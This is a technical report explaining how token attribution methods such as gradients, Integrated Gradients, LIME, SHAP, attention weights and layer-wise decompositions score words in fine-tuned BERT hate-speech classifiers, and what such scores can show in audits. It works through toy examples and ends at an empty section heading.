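# Token-level attribution as evidence for auditing fine-tuned transformer classifiers

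## Fine-tuned classifiers, contested labels and what an audit asks

Token attribution methods try to explain a language model's output by assigning each token (a word or piece of a word) a number meant to measure how much it contributed to that output. Developers of systems that label text as hateful, toxic, biased or misleading often publish these numbers as coloured highlights over the words. A reader sees a removed comment with one or two words in dark red and concludes that those words caused the removal.

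A user may consult such highlights to contest a removal, a moderator to justify one, and an outside researcher to check whether the system treats different groups alike. This report calls all three audits, using the word broadly for any examination of a model's decisions by someone who must justify, check or challenge them. How much a highlight can contribute to an audit depends on how the classifier reaches a decision and on what its labels stand for.

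### From a comment to a probability

Many of these classifiers descend from BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018. BERT is easiest to explain with an example, such as the comment "Women are just so sickening" from HateCheck, a suite of short texts constructed to test hate-speech detectors.

A tokenizer first splits the comment into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,000 entries in BERT. It keeps common words whole but may split a rarer one, such as "sickening", in two. It also adds a special classification token at the front, which corresponds to no word in the comment. Each token then receives an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The embedding is the sum of learned vectors for the token, its position and the segment of text it belongs to. The segment vector matters only when the input is a pair of texts.

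The embeddings pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an operation called attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, to the left and to the right. The layer calculates the weights from the vectors themselves. Twelve of these operations run in parallel, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. By the last layer, the vectors at "sickening" and "women" each carry information about the other word. This mixing is one reason why scoring each word is harder than it looks in a highlighted sentence.

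To classify the comment, the model needs one vector for the whole of it. BERT takes the final vector at the classification token; other designs average the vectors of all tokens. Call this pooled vector c. A linear head, which is a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each class, turns it into one raw score per class, the logits z = Wc. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that sum to one:

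p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the logits are 2.0 for "hateful" and 0.5 for "not hateful", softmax gives probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18. Each probability depends on both logits, so the probability of "hateful" can fall when the "not hateful" logit rises, even if the "hateful" logit stays the same. For this reason, *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, explains the logit by default.

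### What fine-tuning changes

BERT acquires most of its knowledge of language in pretraining, before any training on labels. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in text from books and Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all, and trained the model to predict them. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another. They note that the vector at the classification token is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning for two classes adds only 1,536 new weights in the classification head, but it also adjusts all of the roughly 110 million existing parameters.

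Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the label in the dataset. For the comment above, the loss is 0.20 if the annotators marked it hateful and 1.70 if they did not. In either case, training raises the probability the model gives to the annotators' label. The dataset's definition of hate speech affects the model only through these labels.

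A classifier can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts the labels, even one that is not part of the intended concept, the property the labels are supposed to stand for. Such a feature is called a shortcut. Identity words are the standard example. If most training comments that mention Muslims are abusive, the word "Muslims" helps predict abuse, and a classifier may flag a comment that merely mentions them.

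A test set will usually not expose this, because developers ordinarily draw it from the same collected comments, so the same annotators labelled it and the same accidental correlations hold there. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced the effect using Amazon book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful. They flipped a fifth of the labels at random and inserted a marker token throughout each review. The marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, so a classifier that followed it alone would be right about 80% of the time. Their classifier scored 81% on held-out reviews of the same kind, but only 12% when the marker always pointed to the wrong label. The reviews did contain a usable signal, since a training method that penalises unstable correlations scored 76% and 67% on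 the same two tests. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only the linear head and left the encoder (the layers beneath it) frozen, so the size of the drop may differ under full fine-tuning.

The pattern does appear there, though it is less extreme and nobody planted the correlations. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, a large set of online comments labeled for toxicity and annotated for eight demographic identities. Average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy on the worst of the sixteen combinations of identity and label was 59.0%. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT, did slightly worse on its worst combination, at 55.7%, so better general knowledge of language did not fix the problem.

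Researchers and platforms increasingly build such classifiers by prompting a large language model with the task and perhaps a definition, instead of fine-tuning, as Wang and Song (2026) describe in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. Fine-tuned encoders are still in use, however. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) builds its moderation system on RoBERTa and a multilingual counterpart. Fine-tuned encoders also remain competitive on the labels they were trained on. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) found that the prompted model GPT-6 Sol clearly beat a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, at recognising hate in adversarially written texts, but DistilBERT was marginally better at separating hateful, offensive and normal posts.

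### Labels that embody a choice

The discussion so far has treated the intended concept as known, but the concepts of hate speech, misogyny and media bias are less settled than that of spam. Informed people can label the same text differently because they disagree about the definition. Readers may disagree over whether a contemptuous remark to a woman is misogyny or part of a personal quarrel, and editors over whether a loaded verb in a news report is bias or accurate description. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, describe the same difficulty in psychology, where two experts may differ over what a concept means and where it applies. They add that agreement with human labels is still the usual way to validate a classifier.

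Hate-speech datasets define hate speech differently. Whether "white men are trash" counts, for instance, depends on whether a historically dominant group can be a target. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) compares six widely used datasets on such points. HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, includes men and white people as possible targets. The Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, whose annotators wrote texts to fool classifiers, excludes them, and two of the others do not specify. Datasets also treat slurs differently. Under HateCheck's guidelines, a slur alone does not make a text hateful, since people also reclaim slurs or use the same word in another sense. The annotators for *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) followed the principle that slurs and highly uncivil language often indicate hate.

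A classifier inherits these choices, and it can perform very badly outside its own dataset. Paschalides and colleagues report that DistilBERT reached a macro-F1 (a score that weights hateful and non-hateful texts equally) of 0.80 to 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on. It reached 0.27 when trained on one collection of social media comments and tested on HateCheck. Differing definitions cannot account for the whole drop, as Paschalides and colleagues point out, because the datasets also differ in their sources and annotators.

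Even within a single dataset the annotators diverge. HateXplain gave each of its 20,148 posts to three people, who chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, went back to the individual votes and found that the three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set the rate depended heavily on the majority label:

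| Majority label | Share of test posts with disagreement |
|---|---|
| Offensive | 67.9% |
| Hate speech | 50.5% |
| Normal | 35.5% |

Annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the disputed test posts, somewhat more than the third expected if the three possible pairs of labels were equally common. A BERT classifier trained on the majority labels agreed with them on 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the disputed ones. On a post that divides its annotators two to one, an annotator picked at random matches the majority only 67% of the time, so the classifier could not be expected to do much better than 58%. Its probabilities did little to indicate this disagreement. When annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and the classifier missed the majority label, its average confidence was 0.71.

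Some of this disagreement is surely carelessness, and with three votes per post Muhumuza and colleagues could not separate carelessness from a real difference in where people draw the line. Their one good piece of evidence for a real difference comes from the words HateXplain's annotators highlighted to justify their choices. Among pairs who disagreed over "hate speech" and "offensive", 58% had highlighted sets of words that overlapped by more than half, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had evidently read the post, and they agreed on which words mattered but still chose different labels. This casts doubt on whether a highlight can settle which label is right.

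*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that agreement between annotators is often low even under detailed guidelines, and that hostility to a group is hard to distinguish from criticism of a policy when annotating. Labels also depend on who assigns them. According to research cited in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even after both are trained.

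Most datasets end up with one label per text. The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) reports that dataset creators settled disagreements by simple majority in 48 datasets, brought in additional annotators in 27 and discarded the disputed texts in nine. A single label is reasonable when a platform wants to enforce one policy and has written the guidelines accordingly, but it is harder to defend when the aim was to record how people judge such texts. In both cases the auditor sees only the final label, and for more than half of the surveyed datasets, the creators do not report who the annotators were.

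### Three claims behind a highlight

Poché and colleagues give a simple example of a token attribution. A BERT emotion classifier assigns "joy" to the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", and the highlight falls mainly on "thrilled". Nearly everyone will find this explanation convincing, which makes it plausible. Plausibility is distinct from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used.

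A highlight can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Suppose a classifier flags "Women are just so sickening" because it has learned to react to the word "women". Highlighting "sickening" would be plausible but unfaithful, while highlighting only "women" would be faithful but seem odd to many readers. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning* measures plausibility as the overlap between the highlighted words and those that human annotators marked, and faithfulness as the drop in the predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed. Only the faithfulness test involves the model's behaviour. The paper's system is also trained to bring its highlights closer to the human ones, so a gain in plausibility is expected and is weak evidence of faithfulness.

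Even a faithful highlight can serve as evidence for quite different conclusions. An audit may need any of these:

- Influence: this token affected this output.
- Reliance: the model relies on tokens of this kind generally.
- Concept: the model has learned the intended concept.

The influence claim concerns one decision about one comment. It is the claim that matters to a user who suspects that naming their religion got a post removed. A faithful attribution is direct evidence about this claim, although the result depends on what the method compares the comment with, such as the same comment with the word masked.

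A claim that a classifier relies on a feature covers many comments, including ones nobody has looked at yet. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model needs to know whether that claim is true. A few striking highlights can't establish it, because they may have been picked for being striking. Correlations in the training data can't establish it either. Ravuru and Srivastava examined models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second was associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 10, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa turned out to depend on this pattern.

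People who ask whether a hate-speech classifier works usually want to know whether the concept claim is true, but this is the claim that highlighted tokens support least directly. Khurana and colleagues fine-tuned models on their six datasets and tested them against each dataset's own definition. The models performed much worse than on the original test sets, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had "learned the data, but not the intended aspects". The best of the six models, trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset, still treated attacks on white people as hate speech, which that dataset's definition rules out. A keyword search suggested a reason. Among training texts containing "white", 746 were labelled "hate" and 394 were not, and many of the texts asserted white superiority. If this is the cause, a highlight on "white" would be faithful and the influence and reliance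 claims would both be true, but the model would still have learned something other than what its dataset defined.

A model can have failures of this kind and still score very well overall. Wang and Song gave four prompted language models HateCheck sentences that were identical except for the group they named. All four models exceeded 95% balanced accuracy on the full suite, but one of them missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The HateCheck developers reported a similar weakness in fine-tuned BERT models in 2021. This weakness shows up only when the same sentence is run with different groups in it, and a highlight over a single comment doesn't provide that comparison.

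## How token scores are computed

Consider a classifier small enough to check by hand. It looks for only two words, "not" and "hate". Let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let h do the same for "hate". The logit for the class "hateful" is

f = 2h − 3hn

The word "hate" alone scores 2, while "not" alone and the empty text both score 0. The text "not hate" scores 2 − 3 = −1, because adding "not" turns evidence of hatred into evidence against it.

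The usual attribution methods disagree about whether "hate" gets a positive or negative score, even though the model's formula is fully known. The term −3hn depends on both words, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide it between them. Every method therefore needs further assumptions, such as what to compare the text with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort the methods by these assumptions and conclude that all of them need such assumptions.

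### Gradient norm and gradient times input

A gradient measures how quickly the logit changes when an input changes slightly. For the full text, where h and n are both 1, the two gradients are

∂f/∂h = 2 − 3n = −1

∂f/∂n = −3h = −3

For a BERT embedding the gradient has 768 components, which the user has to reduce to one number. The gradient norm takes the length of this vector:

s_i = ‖∇f with respect to x_i‖

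Here x_i is the embedding of token i. The length of the gradient can be its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) or its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) notes that some studies average the raw values instead. This can give a very different score. A gradient with components 3 and −3 has an L1 norm of 6 and an L2 norm of about 4.2, but a mean of 0.

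In the example, the norms are 1 for "hate" and 3 for "not". A norm is never negative, so it can be used to rank the tokens but not to tell which ones raise the logit and which lower it. The method takes very little computation, since one forward pass and one backward pass through the model, as in training, produce the scores of all tokens at once.

Gradient times input restores the sign by multiplying each gradient by the embedding, component by component, and adding up the products:

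s_i = (∇f with respect to x_i) · x_i

Both inputs are 1 in the example, so "hate" gets −1 and "not" gets −3. The library of Poché and colleagues applies this multiplication by default in its gradient-based methods. The score estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant.

That assumption often fails in a neural network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both gradient scores are also 0, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. A classifier's output can be similarly flat when the input contains more than enough evidence for its decision.

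### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this problem by averaging the gradient over a whole path. The path starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

To score a token, the user adds up the results for its 768 components. The average gradient of the flat function above is 0.5 between 0 and 2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x its full score of 1.

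For "not hate" with a baseline of h = n = 0, both inputs equal α along the path. The scores are

"hate": ∫₀¹ (2 − 3α) dα = 2 − 1.5 = +0.5

"not": ∫₀¹ (−3α) dα = −1.5

Near the start of the path, "not" is almost absent, so increasing "hate" raises the logit. Beyond α = 2/3, increasing "hate" lowers the logit, but its positive contribution before that point is larger than its negative contribution after it.

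Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each of which needs a gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of its correct value, and they advise checking the total. Even in this example, 50 steps are slightly too few. Their summation formula gives 0.47 and −1.53, which add up to −1.06 instead of −1. With 100 steps, the total is −1.03.

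### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, needs no gradients. It removes one word, runs the model again and takes the difference:

s_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Without "hate", the text scores 0, so "hate" gets −1 − 0 = −1. Without "not", it scores 2, so "not" gets −1 − 2 = −3. Gradient times input gives the same scores here because f is linear in each word when the other is held fixed. In BERT, the two methods generally give different results.

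Occlusion takes 21 forward passes for a comment of 20 tokens, one for the full comment and one with each token removed. The user decides whether to delete words or replace them with a mask token, and whether to remove single words or longer spans. An outside auditor can use occlusion on any classifier that returns a score, without access to its parameters. However, occlusion can miss redundant words. If a comment contains two insults and either one is enough for a logit of 1, removing just one leaves the logit unchanged, so both insults score 0.

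LIME removes several words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for a text as follows:

1. Create many copies of the text with random sets of words missing.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's outputs from which words are present, and use its coefficients as scores.

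The linear model is g(z) = b₀ + Σ b_i z_i, where z_i is 1 if word i is present in the copy. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a distance between the copy and the original, usually cosine distance for text, and σ determines how quickly the weights fall as distance increases. LIME also limits the explanation to K words so that a reader can understand it.

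The example has four possible copies, with logits of −1 (both words), 2 (only "hate"), 0 (only "not") and 0 (neither). If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit gives "hate" +0.5 and "not" −1.5, with an intercept of 0.75. It predicts 0.75 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.25 for the full text instead of the true −1, because a linear model cannot represent how "not" changes the effect of "hate".

If the full text has a weight of 1, the copies with one word missing 0.5 and the empty copy 0.1, the scores become −0.4 and −2.4. As the weight of the empty copy approaches zero, they approach −1 and −3, the scores from occlusion. The weighting alone can determine whether "hate" counts for or against the class, and few readers of a highlight will know which weighting produced it.

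LIME takes longer to run when it uses more altered copies of a text. Bastings and colleagues compared 100, 1,000 and 3,000 copies per text, and Ribeiro and colleagues give timings for 5,000. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs on the same text can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME.

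### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the people who produced it. For a text, imagine adding the words one at a time in every possible order. A word's score is the average change in the logit at the moment it arrives:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of words, S runs over all sets of words that exclude word i, and v(S) is the logit when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the M words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

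Two words can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Change from "hate" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "hate", then "not" | 2 − 0 = +2 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| "not", then "hate" | −1 − 0 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | +0.5 | −1.5 |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. It proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, absent features (here, words) get zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. The proof assumes a fixed rule for computing the model's output when a word is absent, so users who choose different rules can get different Shapley values for the same text.

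Exact calculation needs the logit of every subset of words, which for 20 tokens means 2²⁰, or about a million. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, fits a linear model as LIME does but replaces LIME's weights with

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of tokens present and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. For a 20-token comment, a copy with one token present or one token missing gets almost 50,000 times the weight of a copy with ten present. The empty text and the full text have infinite weight, so the linear model must match the classifier exactly on both. In the example, this rules out the error of LIME's linear model and again gives scores of +0.5 and −1.5.

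For text, the SHAP library uses a partition variant by default. It arranges the tokens in a tree that joins neighbours into phrases and phrases into longer spans. It then divides the credit between the two halves of the text, then within each half, and so on down to single tokens. Game theorists call the results Owen values. When the tree is balanced, the time needed to compute them exactly grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with every token.

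The tree can change the scores. Suppose a classifier gives a logit of 1 when all three words of "send them back" are present and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the tree groups "send" with "them" and leaves "back" separate, "back" gets 1/2 and the other two words get 1/4 each. A two-word text can be split only one way, so "not hate" keeps its scores of +0.5 and −1.5.

### Why "hate" has two signs

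| Method | "hate" | "not" | Cost for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | 3 | 1 gradient |
| Gradient times input | −1 | −3 | 1 gradient |
| Occlusion | −1 | −3 | 21 forward passes |
| LIME | −1 to +0.5 | −3 to −1.5 | hundreds to thousands of forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values | +0.5 | −1.5 | about a million forward passes |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | +0.5 | −1.5 | 20 to 300 gradients |

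The scores of −1 and +0.5 for "hate" are both correct, but they measure different effects. Occlusion measures the effect of "hate" in this text, where "not" is present and "hate" lowers the logit from 0 to −1. The Shapley value measures the average effect of "hate", giving equal weight to the cases with and without "not". "Hate" raises the logit by 2 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present, which averages to +0.5.

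For a user who wants to know whether deleting "hate" would make the classifier rate the comment as less hateful, the relevant score is −1, which shows that it would not. The score of +0.5 depends partly on a text the user never wrote, in which "hate" appears without "not". But it also shows that "hate" still counts as evidence of hatred when nothing negates it, which occlusion misses.

The methods also treat the joint term differently. Occlusion adds the full −3 to each word's score, so "hate" gets 2 − 3 = −1 and "not" gets −3. The Shapley value assigns half of the term to each word, so "hate" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and "not" gets −1.5.

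Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here because f contains only products in which each input appears once. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ. Their function returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the input that equals 1, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

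Disagreements like these also occur in BERT. In a film-review example from Bastings and colleagues, the gradient norm gives the name "eastwood" the highest score of all tokens, LIME and gradient times input give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gives it a middling one. Someone who suspects the model of relying on names would find support only in the gradient norm scores.

### Completeness and the choice of baseline

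Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have a property called completeness. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline:

Σ s_i = f(x) − f(x′)

In the example, the integrated gradients scores are complete because 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 − 0. The scores from occlusion and from gradient times input each add up to −4, so they are not complete. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as giving meaning to a score's size and sign. With completeness, a score of +0.5 stands for half a unit of logit, and an auditor can add up the scores of, say, all the identity words in a comment.

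Completeness requires the scores to add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, so the scores change with the baseline, and different sets of scores can all be complete. For example, the model outputs −1 for "not hate", 0 for "not" and 2 for "hate". If the baseline for "not hate" is "not" alone, Integrated Gradients gives "hate" −1 and "not" 0, which add up to −1 − 0 = −1. If the baseline is "hate" alone, "not" gets −3 and "hate" gets 0, which add up to −1 − 2 = −3.

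In practice the user picks from a handful of baselines, none of them clearly neutral:

- An all-zero embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for text because training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. They concede that it doesn't correspond to any valid input.
- The mask token. BERT knows it from pretraining but usually doesn't meet it in fine-tuning.
- The token for unknown words, the padding token, or the average of all embeddings.

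With occlusion and LIME, the user can also delete the word, but this shifts the positions of the words after it and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. The user must also decide whether to replace the special tokens at the start and end of the text. Bastings and colleagues left them in place for LIME. They found that the choice of baseline considerably affected how well Integrated Gradients worked for BERT.

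One can also compare the text with many baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then add up to the model's output for the text minus its average output for the baselines. The result depends less on any one "empty" text, though the user still has to choose the baselines.

For Shapley values, the equivalent choice is how to represent an absent token, and Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common methods. If "not" is absent from "not hate", the software can replace it with a fixed token, with words drawn at random from other comments, or with words that tend to occur with "hate". The third method might produce "I hate", which is more natural. The second and third methods give the same results only if words occur independently of one another, which they don't in language.

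Sundararajan and colleagues, who had probabilities in mind, advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores can be read as dividing up the output itself. In a model with one logit per class, a logit of zero has no special meaning, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a two-class model, the difference between the logits is more informative. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain such a difference in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, where they study how models choose between a singular and a plural verb.

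The choice between logits and probabilities affects the relative sizes of token scores in some methods but not in others. If the toy classifier turns its single logit f into a probability p with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), the gradient of p is the gradient of f times p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every token. For "not hate" it is about 0.2, so the gradient times input scores shrink from −1 and −3 to −0.2 and −0.6, and their ranking stays the same. The factor varies along the path of Integrated Gradients, so the proportions between the scores change. The scores become about +0.13 and −0.36, which add up to −0.23, the change in probability from 0.50 for the empty text to 0.27 for "not hate".

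### Attention weights and the dispute of 2019

A transformer already computes numbers that look like token scores. In each attention layer, every token distributes a total weight of 1 over all tokens:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Q and K are matrices that the layer computes from the token vectors, and d is the length of each row of K. For a classifier, the obvious weights to show are those from the classification token, whose final vector goes into the classification head. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes the simplest version, which averages the last layer's weights over its attention heads. The forward pass that produces the prediction also produces these weights, so getting them takes almost no extra computation.

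A more elaborate version, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. If the classification token gives "hate" a weight of 0.6 in one layer, and "hate" gives "not" a weight of 0.5 in the layer before, this path adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the score of "not". The user chooses the layers, the heads and the rule for combining them. Mihaila instead trains a small network to combine the last layer's weights so that the resulting scores match the words people marked. This method aims more for plausibility than for faithfulness.

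Attention weights can't be calculated from f = 2h − 3hn alone, because they depend on how a network computes the function. They are also never negative, so they couldn't show that "not" lowers the logit.

In 2019 researchers debated whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and inference. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

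Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. On sentences from film reviews, the rank correlation of attention with gradients averaged about 0.4, and with leave-one-out about 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On newsgroup posts, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. Jain and Wallace also searched for very different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and very often found them. In one negative review, the word with the most weight was "waste" under the original weights and "was" under the substitutes, but the prediction was 0.01 with both.

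Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treated the attention weights as independent of the parameters that compute them. Weights inserted by hand may be ones that no trained model would produce, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to look for alternatives. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), they partly accepted the weak correlations but concluded that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention.

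Their objection to the substitute weights is good, but it doesn't apply to the weak correlations. Jain and Wallace also ran a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words before the attention layer. On the film reviews, the correlation between its attention weights and gradients was 0.69, which suggests that mixing is a large part of the problem. They didn't test transformers, but BERT mixes its tokens in twelve layers, so there is little reason to expect raw attention weights to do better there.

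Later methods mostly combine attention with other information. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found early on that attention multiplied by its gradient ranked words better than attention alone.

### Passing contributions through the layers

An attention weight also leaves out what it multiplies. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a very short vector can contribute less than one with a weight of 0.1 and a long vector. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, therefore follow the vectors themselves. They split each token's vector at layer ℓ into parts, one for every input token k:

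x_i^ℓ = Σ_k x_{i←k}^ℓ

DecompX splits each vector into parts, one for each input token. It starts by attributing each input embedding entirely to its own token, then applies the same operations to the parts as to the whole vector. After the attention layer, the parts still add up to the whole because the layer multiplies and adds. The same is true of layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its standard deviation, if one treats the standard deviation as a constant.

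Activation functions are harder, because the output for a sum isn't the sum of the outputs. DecompX divides each neuron's output by its input and multiplies every part of the input by this ratio. Biases, the constants a layer adds regardless of its input, don't come from any token, so DecompX shares each bias among the parts in proportion to the absolute value of their dot product with it. After the classification head, each token has a signed score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit. In each layer, DecompX keeps one vector for every pair of tokens, or 400 for a 20-token comment, while an ordinary forward pass keeps one per token.

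To apply this to the example, the formula needs a network. One that gives the right logit for all four texts is

f = 2h − 3 × max(0, h + n − 1)

For "not hate", the neuron receives 1 from each word and a bias of −1. Its input and output are both 1, so the ratio is 1. DecompX assigns half the bias to each word, leaving each with 0.5, which the factor of −3 turns into −1.5. "Hate" also has its direct contribution of 2, so it scores +0.5 and "not" scores −1.5. If the bias were not shared out, "hate" would score −1 and "not" −3, with a remainder of +3 assigned to neither word. In this example, the scores with the bias shared out equal the Shapley values, and the scores without it equal those from occlusion.

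Layer-wise relevance propagation works in the opposite direction. It starts with the logit and passes it back, dividing each neuron's relevance R_j among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here z_i is the value of input i, w_ij is its weight, and z_j is neuron j's total input, including the bias. Software adds a tiny number to z_j to avoid dividing by zero. In the network above, this rule assigns −1 to "hate", −3 to "not" and +3 to the bias. Arras and colleagues point out that the token scores add up to the logit only if all biases are zero. They also prove that one can compute the scores as gradient times input on a slightly modified model, which takes just one forward and one backward pass.

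The usual version for transformers treats attention weights as constants, and DecompX also fixes them at their forward-pass values. This can miss the influence of a token that only changes how much attention another token receives. The toy formula can be rewritten as 2h × (1 − 1.5n), where "not" only changes the multiplier on "hate". If the multiplier is held at −0.5, "hate" gets the entire −1 and "not" gets 0. (A real attention weight can't be negative, but the omission would be the same.) A newer variant, AttnLRP, avoids this by giving half of a product's relevance to each factor, so some relevance flows through the attention weights to the tokens that determined them. However, its rule for the softmax step doesn't preserve the total.

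Arras and colleagues also examine ALTI-Logit, which assigns part of the logit to the model's feed-forward blocks instead of tracing that part back to tokens. They didn't adapt it to BERT, which has its normalisation steps in a different place.

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, combine several of these ideas in context-aware layer-wise Integrated Gradients. Their procedure for a chosen class is:

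1. At each layer, apply Integrated Gradients to the token vectors, with a baseline and 50 steps, and add up the components of each token to get its relevance R.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight, ∇A.
3. Rescale R, combine it with ∇A, average over the heads and add the identity matrix I, which represents the part of each vector that bypasses attention.
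4. Normalise the rows of the resulting matrices and multiply them across the layers.

The matrix for one layer, before its rows are normalised, is

Ā = average over heads of [ λ × ∇A × norm(R) + (1 − λ) × norm(R) ] + I

The multiplications are element-wise, and the user chooses λ between 0 and 1. Mersha and Kalita set λ = 1 in all their experiments and call this a balanced combination. At that value the second term vanishes, so relevance enters only through its product with the attention gradients. Unlike scores from Integrated Gradients alone, the final scores do not add up to a difference in logits, because of the rescaling and matrix multiplication. With twelve layers, the procedure takes up to 600 gradient calculations, though those for later layers pass through only part of the network.

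Mersha and Kalita give the example of an Amharic post that the classifier labelled as hate speech. The strongest scores fall on the words for "these stupid" and "should be excluded", which seems sensible, but they describe these scores as negative. They define a negative score as counting against the class being explained, so the description fits only if that class is "not hate". Readers need to know which class is being explained to interpret the sign of a score.

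Scores that depend on a model's internal workings raise a further difficulty. Another network with the same four outputs is

f = 2 × max(0, h − 2n) − max(0, h + n − 1)

For "not hate" the first neuron is off, and DecompX divides the second neuron's −1 equally between the two words, so each now scores −0.5. Occlusion and Shapley values don't change, because they depend only on the outputs for the four texts. The Integrated Gradients scores do change, also to −0.5 each, because the method uses gradients at points between the texts, where the two networks behave differently. Integrated Gradients gives identical scores to any two networks with the same output at every point, including points between the texts. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a pair of such networks for which layer-wise relevance propagation gives different scores.

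### From tokens to words, and from comments to word lists

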